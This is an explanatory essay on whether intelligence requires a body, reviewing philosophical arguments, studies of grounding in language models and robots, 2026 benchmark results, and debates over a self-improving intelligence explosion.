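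Bruiger (2018), in *Should Machines Be Tools or Tool-Users?*, objects that nobody can be sure of having identified the right organization. A person can copy a clock perfectly because it follows a human design. Scientists have only their own models of the brain, which no human designed, so a machine built from a model may lack something the model left out. This is a good reason to doubt any particular copy, but it doesn't show that the missing detail would matter, just as an artificial hip can work without reproducing every property of bone.

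Bruiger also defines embodiment as a history of relations with an environment that develops through natural selection, and concludes that a robot is not embodied. The conclusion follows from that definition, but it concerns the robot's past rather than its abilities. If someone could assemble an exact physical duplicate of a living crow, it would have no evolutionary history but presumably still open nuts.

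Functionalism alone does not establish that a program can think. A functionalist can believe that the important functions include keeping a body in balance, which a chatbot doesn't do but a suitable robot might. Ma and Narayanan also rely on the idea that a computation can be moved to different hardware and give the same result. That is true of computations, but whether thinking is a computation is disputed. Jaeger considers it a fallacy to conclude that a process is a computation because computers can simulate it.

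John Searle observed in 1980 that a computer simulation of a storm leaves no one wet, and the worry is that a simulated mind may likewise not be a real one. The usual answer is that some simulations do the real thing. A simulated pocket calculator gives correct sums, so it really calculates. The question is then whether a mind is more like a storm or a calculator, and the answer may differ from one part of the mind to another. If a simulated chemist proposes a drug that works, it has solved the problem, whether or not it experiences anything. Pain is a harder case, because Bruiger describes it as the brain's signal to protect damaged tissue while it heals, and a program with no tissue may have nothing for the signal to be about. Living bodies therefore seem more likely to be necessary for consciousness than for intelligence, though functionalists would dispute even that.

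### Contact with the world, but no body

Ma and Narayanan defend a position between functionalism and the view that intelligence requires a body. They argue that intelligence needs grounding, meaning a consistent connection between symbols and something outside them, but that a body is only one way to get it.

1. A system is intelligent if it has motivation, can predict, understands causes and learns from experience.
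2. Prediction needs no grounding, since language models predict text from statistical patterns.
3. Motivation and learning do need it, because a system can rank outcomes as better or worse only by reference to something beyond its symbols.
4. Understanding causes needs it too, because a system has to act and see what changes.
5. A digital environment with consistent rules can provide all of this.
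6. So intelligence requires grounding but not a body.

They accept that every intelligent agent known so far has been a living organism, but do not think this settles what intelligence requires. They argue that survival is just a long-term goal in a changing environment, difficult enough that animals need intelligence to achieve it. A program could need intelligence to achieve another goal of similar difficulty. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) applies a similar test to its list of 23 constraints on general intelligence, which includes grounding. It lists a constraint only if any general intelligence would need it, not just because humans, the only example available, happen to have it.

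For example, Ma and Narayanan imagine a language model on a server. It can browse the internet, keep files as a memory and write its own tools. Its task is to earn a certain amount of money by a deadline. It might fix other people's code for money, compare how much different kinds of work earn and do more of whatever pays best. A cooperative human transfers money and gives the model access to websites that block bots, but contributes no ideas.

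The example is a good argument that some complicated tasks need no limbs. It is less clear that the agent does without a body, since it relies on its human helper's body whenever it needs one. Ma and Narayanan also assume that energy and computing cost the agent almost nothing, which removes the pressure that defenders of living intelligence consider essential. They define embodiment as presence in physical space, but Brooks cared about the loop between perception and action. Their agent has such a loop, with web pages in place of rooms, so he might reasonably say that the example applies his view to the web.

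Their argument that intelligence doesn't need a body is stronger than their argument that it needs grounding. If four abilities are enough for intelligence and a program can have all four without a body, then a body is unnecessary. But to show that grounding is necessary, they must show that no system could be intelligent without it, and definitions collected from psychologists and computer scientists cannot establish that.

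People know much about the physical world that they cannot put into words, such as how hard to grip an egg. Ma and Narayanan think a system could in principle learn this from images and sound, but they admit that in practice it may need a body. They also expect intelligence to arise first in embodied systems. Engineers may therefore have to give a system a body even if intelligence does not require one in theory, and experiments with language models and robots can test this possibility.

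### Having a body without being embodied

Beaulieu and Kriegman (2023), in *Glamour muscles*, think both sides have misunderstood what a body contributes. Roboticists often say that moving through the world gives a machine a kind of understanding that a program cannot have. Beaulieu and Kriegman reply that choosing a movement is in principle no different from choosing a word. A robot can collect its own data, which may help it learn faster, but like an image classifier, it turns inputs its designers selected into outputs they selected. The title compares such robots to muscles built for show.

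On their account, an animal is embodied because it takes part in forming, maintaining and changing its own body, and will fall apart if it stops. A phone can be programmed to beep more and more urgently as its battery runs down, but a flat battery does it no harm, since someone can charge it the next day and it will work as before. Fragility alone is not enough for embodiment, because whirlpools and soufflés also collapse but do nothing to prevent it.

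This account supports part of what Jaeger says about life and rejects the usual reason for building robots. It also allows a possibility he would rather rule out, that a program that could never move through physical space might be more embodied than "a walking, talking robot" if it had to maintain and remake itself. Beaulieu and Kriegman base embodiment on that activity, and living bodies are perhaps not the only things that can do it.

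Beaulieu and Kriegman cite work by the cyberneticist Gordon Pask that suggests how a system without life might acquire a new kind of input. In the 1950s Pask passed electric current through a solution of metal salts, where it grew fine metal threads. He rewarded the threads with more current when they responded to sound, and they developed into a very simple ear that nobody had designed. Beaulieu and Kriegman say an ordinary classifier cannot acquire a new kind of input. An image classifier will never become sensitive to temperature, even if temperature would help it classify images, unless an engineer adds a sensor.

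Beaulieu and Kriegman argue that this ability would help with problems for which nobody knows in advance what to measure or which actions to allow. That is a reason to want it in a machine, but it doesn't show that a system with fixed inputs must be unintelligent. People have fixed senses too, at least within a lifetime. They detect radio waves and X-rays by building instruments, and a program that can write software and order equipment might extend what it can detect in a similar way.

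A machine that could alter any part of itself could also destroy itself by accident, and its designers could no longer predict from its current construction everything it might come to sense or do.

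## What do language models and robots show about the need for a body?

Several defenders of embodiment have stated or clearly implied what programs without bodies would be unable to do. Some of those predictions are now old enough to check.

### Early predictions

Hubert Dreyfus reported in 1965 that no program could play even amateur chess, and two years later he lost a game to Mac Hack. He protested that he had been describing the programs of the time, not setting a limit for later ones.

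In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. They imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two castaways and learns to imitate their messages. It might manage small talk, but it would be no help if one castaway reported an angry bear and asked how to make a weapon from some sticks. They put a similar plea to GPT-2, a language model of the time, and its replies were useless.

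Today's chatbots give sensible advice about bears. Bender and Koller could reply that the chatbots, unlike the octopus, have read a great deal about bears, and that a useful answer does not prove understanding. But if a program can give good advice about bears after only reading about them, then text can carry practical knowledge about things the reader has never met. And if no answer could count as evidence of understanding, their claim no longer predicts what a program will fail to do.

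Yann LeCun made a similar prediction in January 2022, in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. He said that even a vastly more powerful language model would never learn from text that when you push a table, an object on it moves too, because he thought no text explained anything so obvious. Within about a year, chatbots could correctly describe what happens to the object. His wider point, that describing a movement is much easier than controlling one, has held up better.

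At the Santa Fe workshop three months later, Millhouse and colleagues asked whether it was realistic to expect networks that learn passively from large data sets to achieve robust competence that carries over to new situations. This is harder to test than the question about the table, because the test must be one that the training data could not have prepared the system for.

### Which features of words language models get right

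If people learn words partly through their senses and muscles, a program that learned from text should understand the sensory and movement-related features of words less well than other features. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, tested this by giving four models the same rating tasks that psychologists had given to people. They compared the models' ratings of about 4,442 words with two existing sets of human ratings, one from 829 people and the other from 3,500.

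Seven of the rating scales were fairly general, such as how pleasant a word is or how easily it calls up a mental image. Six measured how much people experience what a word refers to through a particular sense, including sensations from inside the body, and five measured how much they experience it by moving a part of the body, such as the hands or the torso. The models' first responses were objections that they had no bodies, so the researchers asked instead how much human beings experience each thing.

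On most of the general scales, the models' ratings had a correlation above 0.5 with the average human ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement. The correlations were weaker for the senses and movement. Because people also disagree with each other, Xu and colleagues then compared the models with individuals. They tested whether a model agreed with a person less than two people agreed with each other, and counted the cases in which they found no evidence that it did.

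| Features rated | All four models | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|
| General | 16 of 28 cases | 7 of 7 |
| Sensory | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
| Motor | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

All the sensory and motor successes came from GPT-4, which had trained on images as well as text. It improved most over the text-only GPT-3.5 on the scales most closely related to vision, and how closely a scale was related to vision accounted for about 70% of the differences in improvement. For two Google models, the figure was 26%. But GPT-4 also differed from GPT-3.5 in other ways, and the companies do not publish enough for outsiders to separate the causes. Xu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3, a later model that works only with text, did about as well as GPT-4, so training on images cannot be the only way to reach that level.

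Xu and colleagues give two possible reasons why movement was the weakest area. Writers may describe movements less often than sights and sounds, or knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body. The difference matters because better records of movement could fix the first problem. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* reports that other researchers have substantially improved models' sensory and motor ratings without giving the models bodies, by training them further on some of the human ratings. The extra ratings may have supplied missing knowledge, or the models may already have had much of it and needed practice with the rating scale.

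The models in the main experiment date from 2023, but *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models, including more recent ones such as Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4. The researchers gave each model an abstract noun and asked for four properties or situations that came to mind, rather than for ratings. For "art", a person might mention a painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert. The researchers sorted the answers into four groups: senses and movement, emotions and inner states, social life, and word association.

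People are very consistent about which kinds of answer they give to which words. The answers of two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97, but no model's answers correlated with people's at more than 0.37. In a second experiment with 236 other abstract words, the best models reached about 0.33, compared with 0.91 for people. Larger models were not reliably better, and models from different companies resembled each other more than they resembled people.

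The pattern of the gap doesn't match what a simple version of the embodiment thesis predicts, although its size seems to support the thesis. The models mentioned senses and movement about as often as people did, though not for the same words. They fell clearly short on emotions and inner states, and relied too much on word association. When Chlapanis and colleagues asked the same models to rate 751 nouns on scales such as colour, touch and emotion, the best model reached 0.76, compared with a human ceiling of about 0.89, and here larger models did better. The models could therefore supply most of the relevant knowledge when asked for it, but when they answered freely, they didn't use it as people do. This shows that they process words differently from people, but it doesn't show that they would fail at a task.

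### Colour, space and people blind from birth

Colour is a good test of what language can convey, because people perceive it only by sight and scientists have measured how similar different colours look to them. Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, used 330 colour samples that 51 people had named. They placed each sample in a three-dimensional space in which distance corresponds to visible difference. They then looked for a simple formula to turn the numbers that three small text-only models used to represent colour words into positions in that space.

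The researchers tested the formula on colours they had left out when fitting it. As a control, they repeated the procedure with the colours shuffled among the samples. The real formulas explained about 75 percentage points more of the variation than the shuffled ones. Even simple counts of which words occur near each other scored about 70 on the same measure. The researchers also made a stricter comparison, with no fitted formula, by checking only whether similar colours had similar representations. They found a real but weak correspondence, usually below 0.3.

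So text contains a lot of information about how colours are related, but the researchers supplied the colours' true positions when they fitted the formula. A model could represent orange as lying between red and yellow without connecting "red" to the look of a tomato. That missing connection would matter for some tasks, such as picking tomatoes, but not for others, such as advising someone on which paints to mix.

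Researchers have also found spatial information inside language models. *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations* (Milano and Nolfi, 2026) cites studies in which models trained on text track the layout of a place as a story describes it and infer which actions are possible in a situation. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported in 2024 that they could estimate a place's latitude and longitude from a language model's internal activity when it read the place's name. A map worked out from text still counts as a map, even if the program has never visited the places on it.

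People blind from birth also learn about colour without seeing it. John Locke thought that a blind person could learn that marigolds are called yellow but not really understand what that meant. Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021) tested this idea in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*. The National Eye Institute (2021) reports that both blind and sighted participants understood that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and why. Emma Barratt of the British Psychological Society's *Research Digest* writes that blind participants could also make inferences about completely new objects from the kind of thing each object was, and that this knowledge almost certainly comes from language. *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, adds that blind people know that red is closer to orange than to green and that colours form a circle.

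Blind people's knowledge of appearance also has gaps. In a 2019 experiment described by the news site Inverse, 20 blind and 20 sighted adults ordered animals by size and sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour. The two groups did equally well on most tasks, but the blind participants had trouble sorting by colour. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People’s Conceptual Representations* notes that both groups judged elephants to be larger than bears, but only sighted people judged bears to be larger than cows. In another experiment, most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables but did not use colour when asked to sort them.

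These studies are strong evidence that people can understand a sense they have never had, at least well enough to reason about it. They are much weaker evidence about a system with no senses at all, because blind people can touch, hear and move. For example, a blind child who learns that ripe fruit is often red already knows what fruit is through other senses.

### Does training on images or actions help?

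If language models make mistakes because they lack contact with the world, models that also train on images should make fewer. The evidence for this is mixed. *Grounded Concreteness* (Roy, Wang and MacLellan, 2026) compared versions of Meta's Llama models trained with and without images. When both were given only text questions, the versions trained on images rated how concrete words are more like humans do.

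*Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found almost no benefit from training language models on images, using a test with 1,400 multiple-choice questions. One asks whether your elbows are higher or lower than your hips when you stand with your hands behind your back. Another asks whether frying fish or steaming fish is louder. People scored 86%, while the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 69%. In four pairs of models where one was built on the other, training on images added 2.3 percentage points on average. Nearly all the models did worse on questions about vision than on questions about sound, touch, taste and smell, which is surprising for those trained on images.

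Many of the hard questions involved rotating a shape or picturing a body in a certain position, so the difficulty may have been spatial reasoning rather than a lack of sight. Captions on internet pictures seldom describe how people's bodies are positioned. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) also cites a result that goes against the simple prediction. Bavaresco and Fernández (2025) found that text-only representations could capture information about experience, and match human brain scans, better than representations from models trained on images.

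Looking at pictures is passive, however, and embodiment theorists such as Varela stressed action. Milano and Nolfi therefore trained a small network to control an agent on a grid that contained coloured balls, boxes and keys. It learned 108 instructions, such as "go to the red ball", by imitating a program that could already carry them out. The network started with no knowledge of language, so its representation of each instruction depended entirely on the actions it had to produce. The researchers compared these representations with those of several language models and found a match of 0.70 to 0.73 out of 1, almost as close as the match between two language models.

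Milano and Nolfi conclude that language, vision and action lead to partly shared meanings. The instructions may explain some of that result. All 108 combine six action phrases with six colours and three objects, so any system that treats sentences with the same words as similar would arrange them in much the same way. The agent is also very unlike a living body, since it is a triangle that can turn, move forward and handle objects on a grid. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that a system that learns by acting must organize meanings in a way that text cannot reproduce.

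### What systems without bodies did in 2026

The 2026 results in mathematics, software and unfamiliar games show more directly than word ratings whether a program is intelligent.

FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research institute. When Epoch introduced the hardest part, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version in September 2026 and later solved the one remaining problem that no AI had solved. In October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, 2026). Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI said the results without such proofs might contain errors.

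Some defenders of the embodiment thesis expected even mathematics to depend on the body, which makes mathematics a demanding test of the thesis. The linguist George Lakoff and the psychologist Rafael Núñez argued in *Where Mathematics Comes From* (2000) that people understand numbers through bodily experience, such as collecting objects and walking along a path. People may have developed mathematics that way, but an AI system without any such experience can now contribute to it.

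Software tasks test whether a system can work for a long time, check its results and recover from mistakes. METR, an organization that evaluates AI, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR (2026), in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, put this length at 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure longer lengths. Succeeding half the time is far from dependable, and software is unusually convenient for a machine because it can run a program, see what breaks and try again.

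Neither result fully answers the question from the Santa Fe workshop, since a model may have trained on thousands of similar problems. ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games built by the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, addresses this more directly. The games come without instructions, so the player has to try out the controls, work out the goal and then reach it. The score also depends on how many moves this takes. People have solved all of the games. The foundation keeps the games it uses for official scores private.

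When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.50%, from Claude Opus 4.6, according to the revised figures in the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the foundation's standard conditions, according to the foundation's report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

Many people heard about a different score, 99.9%. The same model achieved it on the same day with a different harness, the software that connects a model to the game and controls what it can see and remember. The standard harness works the same way for every company's model, while the other used memory-management features designed by OpenAI. As The Next Web explained in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026), the rise from 62.7% to 99.9% therefore comes from the change of harness, and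 only the lower score is comparable with earlier ones.

Even the lower figure is a serious problem for the view that a system without a body cannot learn its way around an unfamiliar environment. It is less of a problem for Brooks, because playing these games still requires his loop between perception and action. But if a screen and a few keys are enough for that loop, it doesn't require a body.

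Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* that AI struggles with new situations because it lacks a vulnerable body. They write that current systems remain brittle in open-ended settings, which limits them to fairly short tasks or to settings that change little. In their view, an agent that can be damaged, and that will permanently stop working if it fails to maintain itself, has to learn how the world works rather than memorize responses to particular tasks.

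They outline how one could train such an agent but report no experiment, so the benefit is still a hypothesis. The on-screen games suggest that an agent doesn't need to be mortal to cope with something new. But a game has fixed rules and a clear end, and sixteen hours of programming is short compared with the years an animal has to keep itself alive. These results therefore don't refute their prediction about long, open-ended tasks in the physical world.

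### Why a proof can be easier than a cupboard

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in *Mind Children* (1988) that it is fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, and very hard to give them a one-year-old's ability to perceive and move. Like Brooks, he attributed this to the long evolution of perception and movement, and he added that abstract reasoning is so recent that people are not especially good at it. People therefore can't reliably judge how hard a task will be for a machine by how hard it feels to them.

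Robots have improved since then. Many researchers now use vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and a spoken or written instruction and produce movements. *π0.5* (2025), a paper from the company Physical Intelligence, describes robots that trained in about a hundred homes and could then clean kitchens and bedrooms in new ones, working for 10 to 15 minutes at a time. The paper also reports that the robots failed with unfamiliar drawer handles and sometimes opened and closed the same drawer repeatedly while putting things away.

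Independent tests indicate how much robots still can't do. In a 2025 competition, robots in a realistic simulation had to carry out 50 household tasks. *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak, 2025) describes the winning system, which built on π0.5 and scored 26%, with partial credit for unfinished tasks. That result is a year old, and progress in simulation may not match progress in real homes.

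*SALA* (November 2026) reports results on a real robot with 63 ways of moving its joints, trained on recordings of people and on demonstrations in which a person steered the robot by remote control. With the same number of demonstrations, adding more video of people doing the tasks raised the robot's average success rate from 53.75% to 72.5%. More than a quarter of the attempts still failed, even though the robot was trained for these particular tasks. Adding general video of people, up to 2,678 hours, also made the model better at predicting the robot's actions, without any extra data from robots.

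One possible reason Moravec's observation still holds is a shortage of data. People have written billions of pages but have recorded few precise movements together with the forces behind them. If so, robots should catch up as researchers collect more data, and the gains from video support this explanation. Another possible reason is that mistakes can do more harm in the physical world. A program can try a thousand faulty proofs without harming anything, but some physical actions are hard to reverse. Christov-Moore and colleagues point out that taking the lid off a glass jar is easy to undo, but smashing the jar is not. A third possible reason is that good hands are mechanically difficult to build, and more intelligence would not remove that difficulty by itself.

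Engineers also build these robots in the opposite order to the one Brooks recommended, which was movement first and reasoning later. According to *Lost in Reconstruction* (2026), they make vision-language-action models by taking models that have already learned to connect pictures with words and adapting them to control a robot. Much of the robot's understanding therefore comes from a system that never had a body. Programs on servers have so far stayed well ahead of robots at almost everything except moving things, which also counts against Ma and Narayanan's expectation that embodied systems would come first.

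Training a robot doesn't automatically fill the gap in knowledge of movement that Xu and colleagues found. *Lost in Reconstruction* points out that robot models learn movements as positions and changes in physical space, and that their design doesn't ensure that those movements match the meanings of words. Their makers have mostly worked on connecting nouns to objects, and researchers don't yet know whether data about actions helps to ground verbs. A robot could therefore learn to pour a drink without understanding the word "pour" any better.

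### Which claims about bodies still stand

These results are all consistent with the modest claim that the body shapes human thinking. The word studies give it some support, since systems with a very different history from ours associate different things with art or justice. But a system can still solve problems if its way of thinking differs from ours.

The claim that meaning needs contact with the world is somewhat weaker than it was, because text alone turned out to contain much of the structure of colour and space, which the claim's defenders had not expected. But the leading systems of 2026 cannot settle the question, because most of them also train on images, run programs and receive the results, and are corrected by their makers. The evidence fits both a defender's view that this contact gives the systems' words meaning and an opponent's view that it only makes the systems more useful.

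The evidence most weakens the claim that intelligence requires a body acting in an environment. If solving research problems in mathematics, completing a day or two of skilled programming and learning unfamiliar games do not count as intelligence, it is hard to see what the word means in this debate. It is still plausible that skill with physical things requires practice with them. But robots may be able to copy what one of them has learned to all the others, so each robot would not have to practice for itself.

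A program on a server has no living body, so the same results also count against the claim that intelligence needs life, if intelligence means solving problems. But Jaeger and others who make that claim usually define intelligence to include setting one's own goals. Mathematics tests and game scores don't measure whether a system has its own goals, so the results don't bear on that part of the argument. The results also don't show whether any of these systems is conscious.

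### Is it borrowed embodiment?

A defender of embodiment can also reply that language models learned from people, who have bodies. On this view, the colour words in Abdou's study were related in the right way because generations of writers could see. Stevan Harnad, the cognitive scientist who named the symbol grounding problem in 1990, takes a similar view in *Language writ large*. He holds that language models completely lack the connection through senses and movement that links people's words to things. He suggests that some of the apparent depth in their answers may come from constraints built into human language, which show up when a system learns from enough of it.

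This is a convincing account of where the knowledge came from, and robots that learn from videos of human hands are an even clearer case. It supports the claim that bodies were needed somewhere in the history of today's AI, which is different from the claim that each intelligent system needs its own body. A historian who has never fought can learn about a battle from soldiers' letters and then explain why it was lost without the soldiers present.

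Borrowing knowledge from human writing also takes a huge amount of text. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-3 trained on as much text as a person could read in 20,000 years. A child learns to talk from a tiny fraction of that while also handling objects and dealing with people. A body may therefore be a very efficient way to learn about the world, but not the only way, and efficiency matters less to a company that can afford to train on most of the internet.

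A system can learn some things that people have never recorded without observing the world. In chess and Go, programs have learned to beat every human player from the rules alone by playing against themselves, because the rules determine who has won. A computer can check a formal proof in much the same way. But no such rules determine whether a new drug is safe or how an unknown material behaves under stress. Even a system that had read everything people have written would have to find out by experiment. It would need instruments, which people could operate for it or connect to it directly, as in the laboratories that Clark described.

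## Would machine intelligence race ahead once it could improve itself?

A machine that has to run experiments can improve only as fast as the experiments allow. Good's argument omits this limit. Whether an intelligence explosion would follow depends on how much each improvement helps with the next, and on what research requires besides intelligence.

### Good's argument as an equation

Researchers often reduce the argument to one equation, in which an AI system's ability determines how fast that ability grows:

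dA/dt = k × A^r

- A is the system's ability at improving AI.
- dA/dt is the rate at which A is growing at a given moment.
- k is a constant that sets the overall pace.
- r determines how strongly greater ability speeds up further growth.

Suppose that A starts at 1 and that k is 1. If r is 0.5, ability has to quadruple before the rate doubles. If r is 1, doubling ability doubles the rate, as with compound interest. If r is 1.5, doubling ability multiplies the rate by about 2.8.

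| Time | A if r = 0.5 | A if r = 1 | A if r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.4 | Infinite |

Each doubling takes longer than the one before when r is below 1, and less time when r is above 1. In the second case, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. In the last column, A equals 1/(1 − t/2)², where t is time, and the denominator reaches zero at t = 2.

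Nobody expects a real machine to become infinitely able. People who use models in which ability becomes infinite claim only that the curve might fit well for a while before something stops the growth, according to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper the research organization Forethought published in August.

The dispute is largely about r and about bottlenecks that the equation leaves out. In one model in the paper, AI can already do research as well as people, and A measures how efficiently it uses computing power, so doubling A lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. In this model r = 1 + λ − β. λ measures how much extra researchers help, and is less than 1 if they duplicate each other's work. β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as A rises. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, r is 1.2 and growth is faster than exponential. If the values are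 swapped, r is 0.8 and growth is slower than exponential. The explosion in this model is in the amount of research labour, and it could happen without any single AI researcher becoming more intelligent.

### Chollet's case against an explosion

François Chollet, who created the neural-network software Keras and later devised the first ARC test, rejects the idea that a single system could drive such growth. He argued this in the 2017 essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*. Yudkowsky quoted much of it and answered it passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he founded.

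Chollet argues that intelligence is situational, meaning that octopuses and people are each good at the problems their own lives present. He cites the no free lunch theorem, as Goldfeder and colleagues later did, and doubts that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days. He also says that children who grow up in the wild, without human culture, do not develop human intelligence. He concludes that improving the brain alone could not make a mind arbitrarily intelligent, just as speeding up one conveyor belt cannot raise a factory's output. The mind's senses, body and surroundings would have to develop too.

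Chollet then argues that people are currently limited by their environment rather than their brains. A gifted person 10,000 years ago would have grown up without writing, spoken a language of fewer than 5,000 words, and met few intellectual challenges. Even today, people with exceptionally high IQs don't have exceptional power or solve most of the great outstanding problems. He thinks an AI with a superhuman brain, placed in a human body in the modern world, would probably achieve no more than a clever person does.

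On his account, most human intelligence lies outside people's heads, in books, computers, mathematics and institutions. No individual could build a superhuman AI, but civilization might, through the work of countless people over a very long time. That AI would be no more able than a person to build something greater than itself.

That makes civilization the self-improving system, and Chollet thinks we can learn what to expect from its record. Science produces better tools, which help produce more science, yet he judges that physics advanced about as much from 1950 to 2000 as it had from 1900 to 1950. As knowledge grows, scientists need longer training and work in narrower fields. In AI Podcast's interview *François Chollet*, he accepted that people can speed up any problem-solving process, but said that improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. He also suggested in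 the same interview that science adjusts itself to keep progress linear, partly because scientists expect it to be linear.

### The replies from Yudkowsky and Barak

Yudkowsky agrees that no method of learning works in every conceivable world, but says this hardly matters because the actual world is full of patterns. Suppose a coin of unknown bias lands heads four times in a row. Laplace's standard rule puts the chance of another head at 5/6. The rule works for a coin with any bias, so it is more general than a program that always gives heads a 73% chance. People are more general still, because they can also notice that a sequence keeps repeating heads, tails, tails. In the same practical sense, people are more general than octopuses, since people have walked on the Moon.

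He draws a different lesson from children who grow up in the wild. The visual part of the brain also develops badly without light, because it evolved where light was reliably present. The brain likewise evolved where children reliably had other people around them. The children's difficulties therefore don't show how much of intelligence comes from outside, or that a designed mind would need the same upbringing.

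Yudkowsky's main example on the role of culture is AlphaGo Zero. Human players learn Go from stronger players and records of past games, and even a genius who worked out the strategy alone couldn't expect to beat a professional. AlphaGo Zero surpassed human play after playing against itself for three days. He argues that an AI would need some experience of the world, but might need only days of it rather than the decades people need.

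His point that Einstein and the village idiot have nearly the same brain design is also a reply to Chollet's argument from clever people. We cannot tell from Einstein's career what a brain 100 times as large or 10,000 times as fast would do. Similarly, the failure of the cleverest chimpanzees to build rockets did not mean that humans couldn't build them.

To test whether brains are a bottleneck, Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers who think 1,000 times faster than they do now. They would spend much of their time waiting for experiments, so he guesses that progress might be 50 times faster. Any speedup, whatever its size, would mean that brains are part of what limits progress.

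Finally, he rejects the claim that self-improving systems do not grow exponentially, citing the world economy as a counterexample. He broadly agrees that recent science has advanced linearly, but blames human bureaucracies, which he would not expect to slow a single AI system.

Yudkowsky's reply about human variation is convincing, and it removes one of Chollet's main reasons for expecting so little of a superhuman brain. The Go example is less helpful. A computer can play a practice game in almost no time, whereas testing an idea for a better AI model may take a training run lasting weeks. AlphaGo Zero shows that a machine can do without human culture in a closed world such as Go, but the bottlenecks Chollet describes arise in the open world.

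The computer scientist Boaz Barak took a position between the two on his blog, Windows on Theory. He agreed with Chollet that intelligence alone has seldom given individuals great influence. He disagreed about science, which he thinks has been accelerating because its advances help produce further advances. For example, computer simulations help physicists, and quantum physics helps engineers build computers. He also thought that a simulated population of average people would speed up discovery if it were large and fast enough. But he expected the acceleration to continue mainly through better tools and understanding, without an artificial genius. If Barak is right, Chollet could be wrong about how fast intelligence can grow even if he is correct about where it lies.

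### Thorstad's doubts about growth

Unlike Chollet, Thorstad grants for the sake of argument in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that general intelligence exists and that machines may come close to the human level. He questions whether they would then improve fast enough, for long enough, to leave humans far behind. At 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, so ordinary exponential growth may not amount to an explosion. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. That model assumes that the effort going into improvement rises in proportion to the system's intelligence and the difficulty of improvement falls in the same proportion, which makes r equal to 2 in the growth equation.

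Thorstad argues that predicting growth like this is an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence. As a warning, he cites a famous 1960 model that extrapolated world population to infinity by 2026. Demographers now expect population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. A commenter on *Summary*, an abridgement of his paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, replied that the world economy has followed an accelerating pattern for most of history, so a continuation would not be extraordinary. Both are describing much the same history, in which population growth stopped accelerating when richer families had fewer children and extra wealth no longer produced extra people. AI could restore that connection, because a company can spend its revenue on computers that run more AI researchers. This makes renewed acceleration more plausible than it would seem judging by the population figures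 alone, provided that AI can replace researchers.

Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%. In the semiconductor industry, research productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, so the industry needed far more labour and capital to maintain Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two years. He thinks AI researchers would face the same decline, because the difficulty is in the problems themselves.

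His semiconductor figures can also support the opposite conclusion. Doubling every two years for 43 years gives an increase of about three millionfold, while the effort needed to sustain the doublings rose only eighteenfold. If the number of researchers had doubled each time computing power did, it would have grown far faster than the difficulty of the problem. An AI company could do something similar by running more AI researchers on better chips. The reader on the forum pointed out more generally that progress can accelerate even though each doubling is harder than the last. In the equation, harder ideas raise β, but r stays above 1 as long as λ is larger than β.

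This calculation assumes that research needs only researchers, so Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is more serious. If nine-tenths of a process can go faster but the rest cannot, the whole can never become more than ten times as fast. Speeding up the nine-tenths by a factor of 100 makes the whole process only about nine times as fast. Better hardware also requires mines, factories and power stations, and Thorstad finds it implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. Yudkowsky answers that intelligent agents find ways around bottlenecks, as people have done throughout economic history. People often have, but a new factory still takes time to build, however quickly a machine designs it.

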